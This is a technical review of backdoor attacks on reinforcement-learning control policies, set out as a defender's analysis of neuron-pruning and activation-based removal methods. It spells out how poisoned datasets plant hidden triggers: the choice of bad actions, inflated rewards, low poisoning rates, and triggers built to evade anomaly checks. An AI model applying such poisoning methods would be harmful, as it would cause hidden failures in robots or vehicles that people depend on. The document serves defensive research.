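# Removing backdoor triggers from reinforcement learning policies by pruning neurons and correcting activations

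## Backdoored control policies and what a defender has to work with

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, chooses actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each one. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called the policy. In most current work, the policy is a neural network that takes in an observation, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds, and outputs an action, such as the torques for the robot's motors. The sum of the rewards from one run, or episode, is called the return, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase it.

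A backdoor is a hidden link between a pattern in the observation, called the trigger, and a behaviour chosen by an attacker. For example, a backdoored driving policy keeps the car in its lane about as well as a clean policy does, but may steer off the road when the trigger appears. The owner of a suspect policy can train a new one, which takes data and computing time, or try to remove the backdoor from the existing network. They can do this by pruning, which permanently sets the output of chosen neurons to zero, or by correcting the neurons' output values, called activations, while the policy runs. Both methods were developed mainly for image classifiers, so how well they work here depends partly on how closely a control policy resembles one.

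### Learning from recordings

Learning by trial and error is slow for a robot and sometimes dangerous. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains the agent on a fixed dataset of past experience, so it does not act in the environment until training is over. Each entry records a state, the action taken and the reward that followed. D4RL, a public benchmark, provides such datasets for simulated robots, typically with one or two million steps each.

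Many offline algorithms train two networks. A critic estimates the total reward that will follow from taking a given action in a given state, and an actor (the policy network) learns to output actions that the critic rates highly. Because the agent cannot try actions to check the critic's estimates, these algorithms also penalise or restrict actions that differ greatly from those in the dataset.

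Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of an expert instead of a reward. Its most common form, behavioural cloning, is supervised learning in which the network learns to output the expert's recorded action for each state. Whatever the form, the policy can only be as trustworthy as the recordings.

### How BAFFLE plants a trigger

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, attacked offline reinforcement learning through the file alone. Their attacker publishes a dataset and has no access to the training run, the algorithm or the environment. The attack looks for a policy π that minimises

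$$\sum_s \mathrm{Dist}[\pi(s), \pi_n(s)] + \sum_s \mathrm{Dist}[\pi(s+\delta), \pi_w(s)]$$

where π_n is a normal, competent policy, π_w is one that collects as little reward as possible, and s+δ is the state s with the trigger written into it. The first sum keeps ordinary behaviour intact and the second makes the policy fail under the trigger.

The attacker needs π_w to identify very bad actions. Searching the dataset for low rewards is not enough, because the data usually come from a reasonable policy. The attacker therefore runs an ordinary offline algorithm on the same data with the objective reversed, so that training minimises the return. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the resulting agent scored −374, while the best clean agent scored 4,706.

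Next the attacker picks 10% of the steps at random and rewrites them. On the robot tasks the trigger overwrites three velocity readings with their median values from the dataset; on the driving task it is a 4×4 white patch in the corner of the camera image. The attacker replaces the recorded action with the one π_w would take and sets the reward to the 75th percentile of rewards in the clean file, which is high enough to make the bad action attractive without standing out. A critic trained on this file learns that the bad action has high value when the trigger is present, and the actor learns from the critic to take it. The attack also works on behavioural cloning, which ignores rewards, presumably because the network copies the altered actions directly.

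For Half-Cheetah, altering ten per cent of the data means changing 100,000 steps scattered through a file of a million. Gong and colleagues trained agents with nine algorithms on each of four tasks. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents lost 3.4% of their return on average. When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps (a robot episode lasts up to 1,000), the average losses were 63.2% on Hopper (a one-legged robot), 53.9% on Half-Cheetah, 64.7% on Walker2D and 47.4% on the driving task, Carla-Lane.

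To check whether the odd readings alone upset the agents, Gong and colleagues showed the trigger, for one step in every 20, to agents trained on clean data. Those agents lost 3.3% of their performance on average, against 27.4% for poisoned agents on the same schedule, so most of the damage comes from the link the poisoned agents learned. The averages need some care because one of the nine algorithms, an offline version of soft actor-critic, scored −300 on Half-Cheetah before any trigger appeared and so had little performance to lose.

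Later attacks needed less poisoned data. In *CS-GBA*, Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report high success from altering 5% of the data, choosing the steps where a critic's predictions are furthest off. Their trigger sets one sensor reading to its 95th-percentile value and leaves the readings that normally move with it unchanged, so no single reading is out of range. *UBA-ORL* (2026) still builds its poisoned samples from a trigger, a bad action and an inflated reward.

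Imitation learning is easier to poison, at least in a simple setting. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) added a 3×3 red patch to some of the car-racing game frames in which the expert was accelerating, without changing any recorded actions. With 2.31% of the dataset altered, the patch made the policy accelerate in about 96% of the test frames that contained it. The poisoned policy's average score was 839, compared with 841 for an unpoisoned policy.

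### The networks, and what their outputs do

Most of the policies that BAFFLE attacks are small. Gong and colleagues used open-source implementations with their published settings, and the customary actor in such code, for tasks with sensor readings as input, has two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, though some versions add a third. In each layer every neuron connects to every neuron of the next. For Half-Cheetah, with 17 readings in and 6 motor values out, this comes to about 72,000 weights and 512 hidden neurons. ResNet-18, an image classifier common in backdoor research, has more than 11 million weights, over 150 times as many. (Carla-Lane takes images as input, so its policies need convolutional layers in front.)

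The Decision Transformer is a larger policy that treats control as predicting the next item in a sequence. Its input is a window of recent timesteps, each consisting of a state, an action and a return-to-go, which is the total reward still to be collected. The user sets the first return-to-go to the score they want, and after every step the program subtracts the reward just earned. The network outputs the action that fits the sequence. *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used Decision Transformers with three layers, a width of 128 on the robot tasks and a window of 20 timesteps. The standard count for transformer layers of that size gives roughly 600,000 weights, still a small fraction of ResNet-18's.

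A Decision Transformer is trained to reproduce recorded actions, without a critic, and Dai and colleagues found that changing the rewards in the poisoned data made almost no difference to the backdoor. Their attacker starts with a trained model and ten trajectories (about 0.3% of an average dataset), then alternates between adjusting the trigger's values and the model's weights until the trigger produces the chosen action. A defender may therefore have a backdoored policy whose original training data was clean.

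Some policies share a useful property with classifiers, which is that their output scores can change somewhat without changing the decision. The racing policy of Kalra and colleagues scores five discrete actions (do nothing, accelerate, turn left, turn right and brake). If the policy takes the action with the highest score, the exact values don't matter as long as the same action stays on top. Suppose accelerating scores 2.0 and the runner-up scores 1.1. If damage to the network lowers only the top score by half a point, to 1.5, the policy still accelerates.

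Continuous actions have no such margin. In Half-Cheetah, the policy outputs six motor commands, and the simulator applies them directly. If damage to the network changes one command from 0.40 to 0.55, the leg gets the wrong torque on that step, and the next observation comes from a slightly different posture. In a fully connected actor, every neuron in the last hidden layer feeds into every motor command, so removing one neuron can disturb all six.

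### Measuring skill and measuring the backdoor

Clean return is the average reward a policy collects per episode when no trigger is present. Gong et al. and Dai et al. both averaged over 100 episodes. Raw returns are hard to compare across tasks, since a good score is around 3,000 on Hopper and around 440 on Carla-Lane.

Benign task performance (BTP) adjusts for reward scale by dividing the backdoored policy's clean return by that of the unattacked model. Dai and colleagues clip this ratio to between 0 and 1. A BTP of 0.9 means the policy keeps 90% of the original return. The ratio is not meaningful when returns are negative or close to zero, which happens on Carla-Lane, where crashes earn negative reward.

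Gong and colleagues avoid that problem by measuring from the return of the deliberately bad agent instead of from zero. On Hopper, where the bad agent still earns 252, this makes the percentage loss larger. One of their agents fell from 3,564 to 732 under the trigger, losing 79% of its raw return but 85.5% on their scale. On Carla-Lane, where the bad agent's return is −143, the percentage loss is smaller. An agent that fell from 419 to 216 lost 48% of its raw return but only 36.1% on their scale. Their figures must therefore be converted before they can be compared with a BTP.

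Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered steps on which the policy takes the attacker's action. With discrete actions this is a simple count, although the count needs a baseline: in the racing game an unpoisoned policy already accelerated in 30.8% of the test frames. With continuous actions the output will hardly ever equal the target exactly, so a tolerance has to come in. Dai and colleagues trigger the policy at a single step in each episode and count a success only if every component of the action lies within ε of the target:

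$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left(|a_{k,j} - a^{\dagger}_{j}| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every } j\right)$$

Here N is the number of episodes, a_k is the action at the triggered step of episode k, a† is the target action, and j runs over the action's components. The test is strict because every component must be within tolerance. If each component lands within tolerance 95% of the time, independently of the others, the attack succeeds on about 86% of tries with Hopper's three motors and about 29% with the 24 outputs of a simulated hand turning a pen.

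The choice of target also matters. Across tasks and models, the attack of Dai and colleagues reached an average ASR of 0.979 when the target was the maximum value on every output, and 0.550 when the target was a series of evenly rising values. This is probably because outputs are capped at the maximum, so an attack can push them too far and still hit that target, while a target in the middle of the range requires precision.

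A backdoor can also remain harmful when ASR is low, because an output just outside ε counts as a failed attack even if it still makes the robot fall. Dai and colleagues saw something similar after fine-tuning (further training on clean data) had suppressed their trigger. ASR fell almost to zero, but the actions stayed near the target.

ASR in this sense does not apply to BAFFLE, because the attack has no fixed target action, so the evidence is lost return. For attacks that do have a target, Cui, Han and colleagues argue in *BadRL* that ASR is not enough by itself, because a wrong action may be harmless in one state and lose the game in another. The racing experiment supports this, using the same trigger and the same kind of poisoned policy in two tests. With a budget of 100 triggered steps at random moments, the average score fell from 833 to 795. When the attacker used the trigger only at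 moments when the policy was nearly certain of some other action, the score fell to −4,732. Consecutive steps also do more harm than scattered ones. On Half-Cheetah, 20 triggered steps in a row reduced the return of BAFFLE's poisoned policies by 53.9%, compared with 12.9% for 20 steps spread evenly over the episode.

### The defender's position

The defender has the policy's weights, so they can run any observation through the network, read every activation, and change or delete any part of the network. They also have some clean episodes, which should come from their own runs or a trusted source because the policy's training data may be poisoned.

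Some defenders also have a simulator. Those without one can check whether an edited policy still outputs the recorded actions on clean observations, but they cannot safely measure its return. Small errors that look harmless in this check can add up over an episode.

The defender does not have the trigger, the target action or the poisoned data. Recovering the trigger first would make removing the backdoor easier, but it is difficult. Gong and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, an image-classification method that searches for a small input change that reliably forces one output, and it identified 2 of their 36 poisoned agents. They attribute this partly to the attack having no single target outcome to search for. Looking for unusual sensor values won't help much against triggers made of median or 95th-percentile values.

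Pruning is attractive to the defender because some versions need only what the defender already has. Fine-pruning, for instance, deletes neurons that are rarely active on clean data, then briefly trains the network on more clean data. Checking whether it worked is harder. A researcher who planted the backdoor can recompute ASR after every deletion and knows the unattacked model's return, which is needed to calculate BTP. The defender can't calculate either metric and can only compare the edited policy's clean return with that of the policy they received.

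## Scoring neurons for removal using clean data only

A defender pruning a suspect policy has to choose which neurons to delete without seeing any triggered observations. The usual approach is to score every neuron using only the weights, or the weights and some clean data, and delete those at one end of the ranking. Most of these methods also rely on a class label, which a policy that outputs motor commands doesn't have, so they need a substitute.

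### Fine-pruning

Early studies of backdoored image classifiers found that triggered inputs activate neurons that stay silent on clean inputs. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, based a defence on this observation. Its steps are:

1. Feed clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of every neuron in the chosen layer.
2. Rank the neurons from the lowest average to the highest.
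3. Delete the lowest-ranked neuron, measure accuracy on clean data again, and go on to the next one.
4. Stop when accuracy falls below a limit fixed in advance.
5. Train the remaining network briefly on clean data.

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, where deletions have a larger effect on the network's behaviour, and counted each output channel as one neuron. In their experiments, pruning went through roughly three phases. The first deletions changed nothing because neither clean nor triggered inputs activated those neurons. The next deletions removed neurons that only triggered inputs activated, so the attack success rate fell while accuracy stayed high. The last deletions removed neurons needed for clean inputs, so accuracy dropped and the procedure stopped.

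The 2018 tests covered three backdoored classifiers. Once pruning had reduced clean accuracy by more than 4%, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. These figures are for pruning alone, before further training. Any wrong answer counted as a success for the traffic-sign attack, which makes it harder to suppress.

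An attacker who anticipates pruning can defeat it by making the backdoor share neurons with normal behaviour, so Liu and colleagues added the training stage. With both pruning and training, the attack success rate (ASR) for the original three attacks was 0%, 2% and 29%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. Training without pruning left ASR at 44% for speech and 92% for traffic signs. A neuron that outputs zero on every clean input gets no gradient from clean data, so training barely changes its weights.

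Most of the procedure carries over to a policy. Clean episodes supply the inputs. Instead of checking accuracy, the defender can measure error against recorded actions or, with a simulator, the return on clean episodes, though noise in the return complicates the stopping rule. Choosing which layer to prune is harder. In the usual two-layer actor, the second hidden layer is the closest match to the last convolutional layer. The classifiers lost their backdoors only after 68% to 82% of the pruned layer's neurons were removed. Removing the same share of the actor layer's 256 neurons would leave only 46 to 82 to produce every motor command.

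### The dormancy score

Average activations are hard to compare between layers, because some layers run at larger values than others. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide each neuron's mean absolute activation by the mean for its layer:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{x}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

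Here h_i(x) is the activation of neuron i on input x, H is the number of neurons in the layer, and the averages run over a chosen set of inputs. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ.

In a layer of four neurons with mean absolute activations of 0.9, 0.6, 0.02 and 0.48, the layer's mean is 0.5, so the neurons score 1.8, 1.2, 0.04 and 0.96. (Sokar and colleagues describe the scores in a layer as summing to 1, but their formula makes them average 1, so these sum to 4.) The third neuron is dormant at τ = 0.1 but not at τ = 0.025, and at τ = 0 a neuron is dormant only if its activation is zero on every input. Sokar and colleagues used all three thresholds in different experiments, so a count of dormant neurons means little unless τ is given.

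Within a layer, the score ranks neurons in the same order as their raw average activations. The orders can differ across layers, which matters when a defender wants one cut-off for the whole network. A neuron averaging 0.04 in a layer whose mean is 0.05 scores 0.8, so it is nearly as active as the average neuron in that layer, but a cut-off on raw activations might remove it.

### Dormant neurons without an attack

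Fine-pruning works best when the neurons that are silent on clean data are mostly the ones the backdoor uses. This is doubtful in reinforcement learning, because training produces silent neurons even without an attacker. Sokar and colleagues trained DQN, a standard algorithm for playing Atari video games, and found that the percentage of dormant neurons rose steadily through training.

They traced most of the effect to moving targets. A DQN learns to match values computed partly from its own earlier estimates, so the targets shift as it learns. To isolate this, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The number of dormant neurons fell over time when the labels stayed fixed, but when they shuffled the labels every 20 passes through the data, it rose sharply after each shuffle. Training the DQN on a fixed dataset of recorded experience did not help,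 but replacing its moving targets with fixed random ones made the number of dormant neurons fall.

Sokar and colleagues' experiments with soft actor-critic, which trains an actor and a critic together, are the most relevant to small control policies. Each network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and was trained on the control tasks Half-Cheetah, Hopper, Walker2D and Ant. Dormant neurons accumulated in the actors as well as the critics. Deleting these neurons every 200,000 steps made no visible difference to performance.

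Ordinary training also leaves neurons dormant, and a defender can expect to prune them without losing much return. But many dormant neurons do not by themselves make a policy suspicious. If the return is unchanged after pruning, the defender has learned nothing about the backdoor, because the same thing happens in policies that never had one. Suppose ordinary training has silenced 60 neurons in a layer and the backdoor relies on 5 others that are weakly active on clean data. Pruning could remove all 60 and leave the trigger working.

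The percentage of dormant neurons in a policy probably depends on how it was trained. Behavioural cloning and Decision Transformers learn from recorded actions that never change, as in the fixed-label experiment, so they may have fewer dormant neurons. An actor trained against a critic has a target that changes during training, even when the dataset is fixed. Larger networks don't seem to have a lower percentage of dormant neurons, since doubling or quadrupling the DQN's width left it about the same.

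### Which clean states to record

A neuron's dormancy score depends on the states used to compute it. Suppose a neuron in a walking robot's policy outputs 2.0 when the robot stumbles and zero otherwise, and the robot stumbles on 5 steps of a 1,000-step episode. The neuron's mean activation is 0.01, so if the layer's mean is 0.5, its score is 0.02 and it counts as dormant at both τ = 0.025 and τ = 0.1. On the stumbling steps alone, its score would be about 4. If a defender deletes this neuron, the robot will still walk normally but will respond worse when it stumbles.

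Recording more ordinary walking won't change this average. The defender can instead split the clean states into groups, such as the start of an episode, steady running and the steps after a push. They can then score every neuron in each group and delete only those that score low in all of them. With a simulator, the defender can collect recovery states by starting the robot in awkward postures or shoving it. Without one, the best source is a trusted recording of a clumsy policy, which will contain more near-falls than a recording of an expert. For a Decision Transformer, the recordings should also cover the return-to-go values the user intends to set, because those values are part of the input.

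Sokar and colleagues found about the same percentage of dormant neurons with 32, 64, 256 or 1,024 inputs. A small sample may therefore be enough to estimate the percentage, but it is less reliable for protecting a particular neuron, because it can miss rare states in which that neuron is active. If a state type makes up 0.5% of the data, a random sample of 32 has about a 15% chance of containing at least one example, while a sample of 1,024 almost certainly has one.

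The recordings must also be free of triggers. If 10% of the steps contain one, as in the files that Gong and colleagues poisoned, a trigger neuron that outputs 1.0 on those steps and zero elsewhere has a mean activation of 0.1. In the same layer it scores 0.2, which is above both thresholds, so it isn't pruned. Even clean data may activate trigger neurons a little, because a running robot constantly passes through BAFFLE's median velocities, though seldom through all three at once.

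### Replacing the class label

The later methods, apart from one that uses only the weights, need a loss, a number that grows as the network's behaviour on clean data gets worse. For classifiers it is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. A policy with discrete actions, like the car-racing policy of Kalra and colleagues, can keep this loss and treat the recorded action as the class. For continuous actions the natural replacement is the squared distance from a reference action:

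$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\theta(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, s_i is a clean state and a_i is the reference action for it.

The error can be measured against the actions in a trusted recording or against the outputs of the policy as the defender received it. Recorded actions may come from a different or weaker policy, in which case a low error would mean imitating that policy. The received policy's own outputs avoid this problem, and on clean states they should be mostly free of the backdoor. However, before the weights change, the error against these outputs and its gradient are both exactly zero, so a method that starts by increasing the error has no direction to move in. A small random change to the weights solves this.

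Under either choice, the squared error penalizes deviations of the same size equally in every state, although the same deviation may be harmless in mid-stride but cause a fall on landing.

### Weight magnitude and channel Lipschitz pruning

The simplest score ignores activations and measures the size of a neuron's incoming weights, w_k:

$$\lVert w_k \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j w_{kj}^2}$$

Engineers who shrink networks to save computing time delete the neurons with the smallest values, assuming that small weights contribute little. Backdoors complicate this. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, measured what happened to backdoored image classifiers when they deleted one filter at a time (a filter is the set of weights that produces one channel). For each filter k they computed two differences:

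$$\mathrm{CLC}_k = L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_{-k}) - L_{\text{clean}}(\theta), \qquad \mathrm{BLC}_k = L_{\text{trig}}(\theta_{-k}) - L_{\text{trig}}(\theta)$$

The clean loss change (CLC) measures how much removing filter k harms normal behaviour, and the backdoor loss change (BLC) measures how much it harms the attack. θ₋ₖ is the network without filter k, and L_trig is the loss on triggered inputs labelled with the attacker's class. A defender can compute CLC for a policy from the action error above, but needs the trigger to compute BLC.

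Most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters with the same CLC. The likely reason is that the weights serving the trigger add to a filter's size but not to its usefulness on clean data. Li, Jiang and Yi therefore give each filter a multiplier, or mask, m_k between 0 and 1 and look for the masks that minimise

$$L_{\text{clean}}(m \odot \theta) + \lambda \sum_k m_k \lVert w_k \rVert_2$$

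where ⊙ multiplies each filter's weights by its mask and λ sets the price of keeping large weights. Filters that are large but of little use end up with low masks, and the defender deletes them. For some advanced attacks this was not enough, because their backdoor filters were small and looked like ordinary redundant ones. Li, Jiang and Yi added a step that first weakens the clean filters so that the small backdoor filters stand out.

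The method assumes that training included weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero and so shrinks useless neurons. Code for training actors often omits it. Without weight decay, the weights of a neuron that fell silent during ordinary reinforcement learning would not shrink, and this measure could not distinguish it from a backdoor neuron. Removing such a neuron would do no harm, but it would add a false positive.

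Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reach a related score by a different argument. A trigger is often a small change to the input that causes a large change in the output, so the neurons that detect it should be unusually sensitive. The Lipschitz constant of a function measures this sensitivity. It is the smallest number that, multiplied by the distance between any two inputs, is at least the distance between their outputs. For neuron k in layer l of a network with ReLU activations (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), the constant is at most

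$$\lVert w_k^{(l)} \rVert_2 \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma\!\left(W^{(i)}\right)$$

where σ(W⁽ⁱ⁾) is the largest factor by which the weight matrix of layer i can stretch any input. All neurons in a layer share the product, so only their own weights matter for comparing them. In a convolutional layer, Zheng and colleagues use the largest stretch of each channel's reshaped weights. In a fully connected actor the score is just the magnitude again, but now the defender deletes the largest neurons.

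The method removes neurons whose scores exceed their layer's mean by more than u standard deviations, with u set to 3 for CIFAR-10. If a layer has 256 neurons with normally distributed scores, about 0.35 neurons on average would exceed this cut-off by chance, so the method would remove nothing from most clean layers. In the classifier tests, it reduced the average attack success rate from 98.7% to 2.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, taking under three seconds on an ordinary processor.

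This score uses no labels, loss or data, so it can be applied to a policy without finding substitutes for them. Its weakness is that it relies on a distance between inputs, and a robot's state mixes joint angles with speeds. A first-layer neuron that reads a sensor with a small range needs large weights even if it has nothing to do with a backdoor. Scaling every reading to a similar range, if the policy's code doesn't already do so, removes part of the problem. Balancing may also require neurons that respond sharply to small changes in tilt or velocity, and the cut-off can't distinguish those from neurons that detect a trigger.

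### Adversarial neuron pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, began by damaging networks deliberately. They multiplied each neuron's incoming weights by 1 + δ_k and its bias (the constant added to its input) by 1 + ξ_k, so that its output became

$$h_k = \phi\big((1+\delta_k)\, w_k^\top h_{\text{prev}} + (1+\xi_k)\, b_k\big)$$

where φ is the activation function and h_prev holds the outputs of the previous layer. Keeping every δ and ξ between −ε and ε, they searched for the combination that most increased the loss on clean images. Backdoored classifiers made more errors than a clean one under the same limit, and most of the errors went to the attacker's class, even though no image contained the trigger.

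Wu and Wang attribute this to dormant neurons becoming active. Suppose that on a clean input, the weighted sum of a ReLU neuron's inputs is 0.5 and its bias is −1.0. The total is −0.5, so the neuron outputs zero. With δ = 0.4 and ξ = −0.4, the weighted sum becomes 0.7 and the bias −0.6, so the neuron outputs 0.1. If the backdoor depends on that neuron, a larger perturbation of the same kind can produce the attacker's behaviour without the trigger.

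Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) looks for masks that keep the network accurate both normally and under the worst such push:

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \Big[\alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\xi \in [-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta) \odot w,\, (1+\xi) \odot b\big)\Big]$$

The standard settings were ε = 0.4 and α = 0.2, which puts most of the emphasis on the perturbed network. After 2,000 rounds of optimisation on 500 clean images, the defender zeroes the weights of every neuron whose mask is below 0.2. ANP keeps the bias, so a pruned neuron with a positive bias still passes on a constant value. In the original test on CIFAR-10, ANP reduced ASR to below 1% for five of six attacks and to about 4% for the sixth. It did this without further training and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points.

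For a policy, both terms of the formula can use the action error, but the inner search then behaves differently. If a healthy neuron contributes 0.25 to a motor command, scaling its weights and bias up by 40% raises that contribution to 0.35. The full shift counts toward the action error, with no margin to absorb it, so the search may favour the neurons that contribute most on clean data over the hidden backdoor neurons. A smaller ε might help. Wu and Wang had to reduce it from 0.4 to 0.2 for MobileNet-V2, a compact image classifier, because the optimisation failed to converge at the higher value.

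They also tried pruning different layers of a four-layer network for handwritten digits. Deleting two neurons in the second, convolutional layer left an ASR of 0.43% and an accuracy of 99.04%. Deleting 150 neurons in the fully connected layer left an ASR of 4.42% and cut accuracy to 92.48%. Although this is one small experiment, it suggests that pruning may work less well on standard sensor-based actors, which consist entirely of fully connected layers.

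### Unlearning and recovery

Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP), from Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, makes the network forget its normal task first. Training on the clean data runs in reverse, increasing the loss until accuracy is close to random guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Because the data contain no triggers, the backdoor mostly survives. The defender then freezes these damaged weights, θ̂, and tries to restore accuracy using only one mask per filter:

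$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} L(m \odot \hat\theta)$$

The masks can scale down whole filters but can't repair individual weights. Filters that held the backdoor tend to get masks near zero, and the defender deletes those filters from the original, undamaged network.

When Li, Lyu and colleagues removed the mismatch between the two steps by letting recovery change individual weights, recovery mostly reversed the forgetting and left the backdoor in place. With masks, deleting 41 neurons from a classifier backdoored by a simple patch attack reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0.2%. Wu and Wang count 4,810 neurons in that classifier, a ResNet-18, so the deletions removed fewer than 1% of them.

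A policy needs a different stopping point for the forgetting step, since random guessing has no obvious equivalent for motor commands. The defender could stop when the error reaches that of a policy that always outputs the average recorded action, which equals the variance of those actions. For a command spread evenly between −1 and 1, that error is about 0.33. Going further is risky, as Li, Lyu and colleagues found that too much forgetting hurt accuracy in four of five attacks. Many actors also squash their outputs into a fixed range, so prolonged forgetting would push the commands to the limits of the range, where gradients almost vanish and recovery becomes difficult. Separating the two steps should also work for a policy, because a neuron in the second hidden layer has 256 incoming weights and only one mask.

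A backdoored classifier that has unlearned its task tends to assign the attacker's class to every clean image, which reveals the target. A policy with a few discrete actions, or with one fixed target action, might reveal its target in the same way. BAFFLE has no single target action, so unlearning would reveal less about the attack.

RNP has weaknesses that could matter for control. Li, Lyu and colleagues report that it works poorly when the attacker poisoned 1% of the data or less, and that it fails on compact networks such as EfficientNet without further training. Sensor-based policies are even smaller. Using ten times the usual amount of clean data also lowered accuracy from nearly 90% to below 30% for two attacks whose triggers cover the whole image, perhaps because those triggers overlap with ordinary image features.

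### How the methods compare on classifiers

The ANP, channel Lipschitz pruning and RNP papers each compare against fine-pruning, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 500 clean images for every method that needs data. The table gives average ASR in per cent.

| Test | No defence | Fine-pruning | ANP | Lipschitz | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang, 6 attacks | 97.6 | 21.3 | 1.2 | – | – |
| Zheng and colleagues, 7 attacks | 98.7 | 39.3 | 18.2 | 2.8 | – |
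| Li, Lyu and colleagues, 12 attacks | 96.3 | 56.5 | 14.3 | – | 5.0 |

Each paper reports the best results for its own method. ANP scores much worse in the two papers that propose competing methods, partly because they test harder attacks. But results also differ for the same attack. Against WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, fine-pruning left an ASR of 1% in Zheng and colleagues' test and 69% in Li, Lyu and colleagues' test. Both teams say they tuned fine-pruning for its best performance, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger shouldn't expect to reproduce the better figure.

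Li, Yu and Yi (2024), in *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, argue that fixed scoring rules work poorly because backdoor neurons have different properties in different attacks, networks and layers. They instead train a reinforcement learning agent to choose which neurons to delete, rewarding it for damaging the backdoor and preserving accuracy. This method isn't an option for someone with only clean episodes, because the reward requires an approximate trigger. They reconstruct the trigger with Neural Cleanse, which failed on nearly all of BAFFLE's poisoned agents.

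Li, Yu and Yi also found filters in a backdoored classifier with both a positive CLC and a positive BLC. Deleting any of these filters weakens the attack but also harms normal behaviour, so pruning cannot remove that part of the backdoor without this harm, however the filters are ranked.

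## Do policy networks contain neurons that serve only the trigger?

Pruning removes a backdoor with little harm to normal behaviour only if the backdoor relies on neurons that normal behaviour doesn't need. Li, Yu and Yi studied classifiers that only partly met this condition, because some filters helped with both the attack and the ordinary task. It is harder to tell whether small control policies meet it, because researchers have used quite different kinds of evidence to label neurons as "backdoor neurons".

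### Three conditions and a test for each

A trigger neuron responds to the trigger and is necessary for the backdoor but not for normal behaviour. A neuron can meet one or two of these conditions without meeting all three.

To test for a response, a researcher takes clean states, writes the trigger into a copy of each, and compares the activations of neuron k:

$$R_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h_k(s_i+\delta) - h_k(s_i)\big]$$

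The two states in each pair differ only in the trigger, so any difference in activation comes from it. Whether the backdoor needs the neuron is a separate matter, and finding out means deleting the neuron and measuring the attack success rate (ASR) again. The same deletion shows what normal behaviour loses:

$$\Delta \mathrm{ASR}_k = \mathrm{ASR}(\theta) - \mathrm{ASR}(\theta_{-k}), \qquad \Delta J_k = J(\theta) - J(\theta_{-k})$$

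Here θ₋ₖ is the network without neuron k and J is the clean return. A trigger neuron has a large ΔASR and a ΔJ close to zero. Li, Jiang and Yi computed the corresponding changes in backdoor loss and clean loss for classifiers. For BAFFLE, the return lost under the trigger replaces ASR. A defender can calculate only ΔJ because they don't have the trigger.

Deleting neurons one at a time can miss neurons that matter. Suppose a motor command is 0.2 on a clean state, the attacker's target is the maximum of 1.0, and three neurons each add 0.5 when the trigger appears. The total is 1.7, which the policy clips to 1.0. Deleting any one of the three leaves a total of 1.2, so the attack still succeeds and ΔASR is zero for every neuron tested. The backdoor's dependence on these neurons shows up only when at least two are deleted together, which lowers the command to 0.7 or less.

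Noise in the clean return can make a useful neuron look unnecessary. If the return has a standard deviation of 10% of its mean across episodes, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 1%, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.4%. A neuron whose removal lowers the return by 1% would therefore seem to have no effect, but deleting sixty such neurons could ruin the policy.

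A trigger can also work by switching a neuron off. If a neuron normally outputs 1.0 to keep a robot upright and the trigger pushes it to zero, the response test will clearly flag that neuron. But deleting it would make the robot behave as if the trigger were always present.

Experiments on language models show that testing whether a network responds to a trigger can give a very different result from testing whether any one part is necessary for the backdoor. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) examined a backdoor in a model that reasons in continuous vectors instead of words. A linear classifier reading the first of those vectors recognised triggered inputs perfectly. Yet no single attention head, one of the parts that pass information between positions in the sequence, was necessary, since deleting any one of them had a causal effect of at most 0.03.

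Indirect evidence can also be misleading about where a backdoor is located. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compared clean and poisoned adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a language model. Growth in the weights suggested that the backdoor was mainly in one group of them. A causal test then replaced poisoned activations with clean ones, one group at a time. Replacing those of the suspected group cut the attack's success from 73% to 10%, but replacing those of a group whose weights had grown less cut it to 3%. *LLM Forensics* (2026) first finds features that respond selectively to a trigger, then separately tests whether they control the model's behaviour.

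### The MiniGrid activation study

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, examined whether a control policy's activations would reveal a trigger that an existing defence missed. The defence filtered each observation to remove anything unlike clean play. On the Atari game Breakout, it removed a white square from the corner of the screen but failed when the trigger was a missing tile in the wall of bricks, because a gap there looks like ordinary play.

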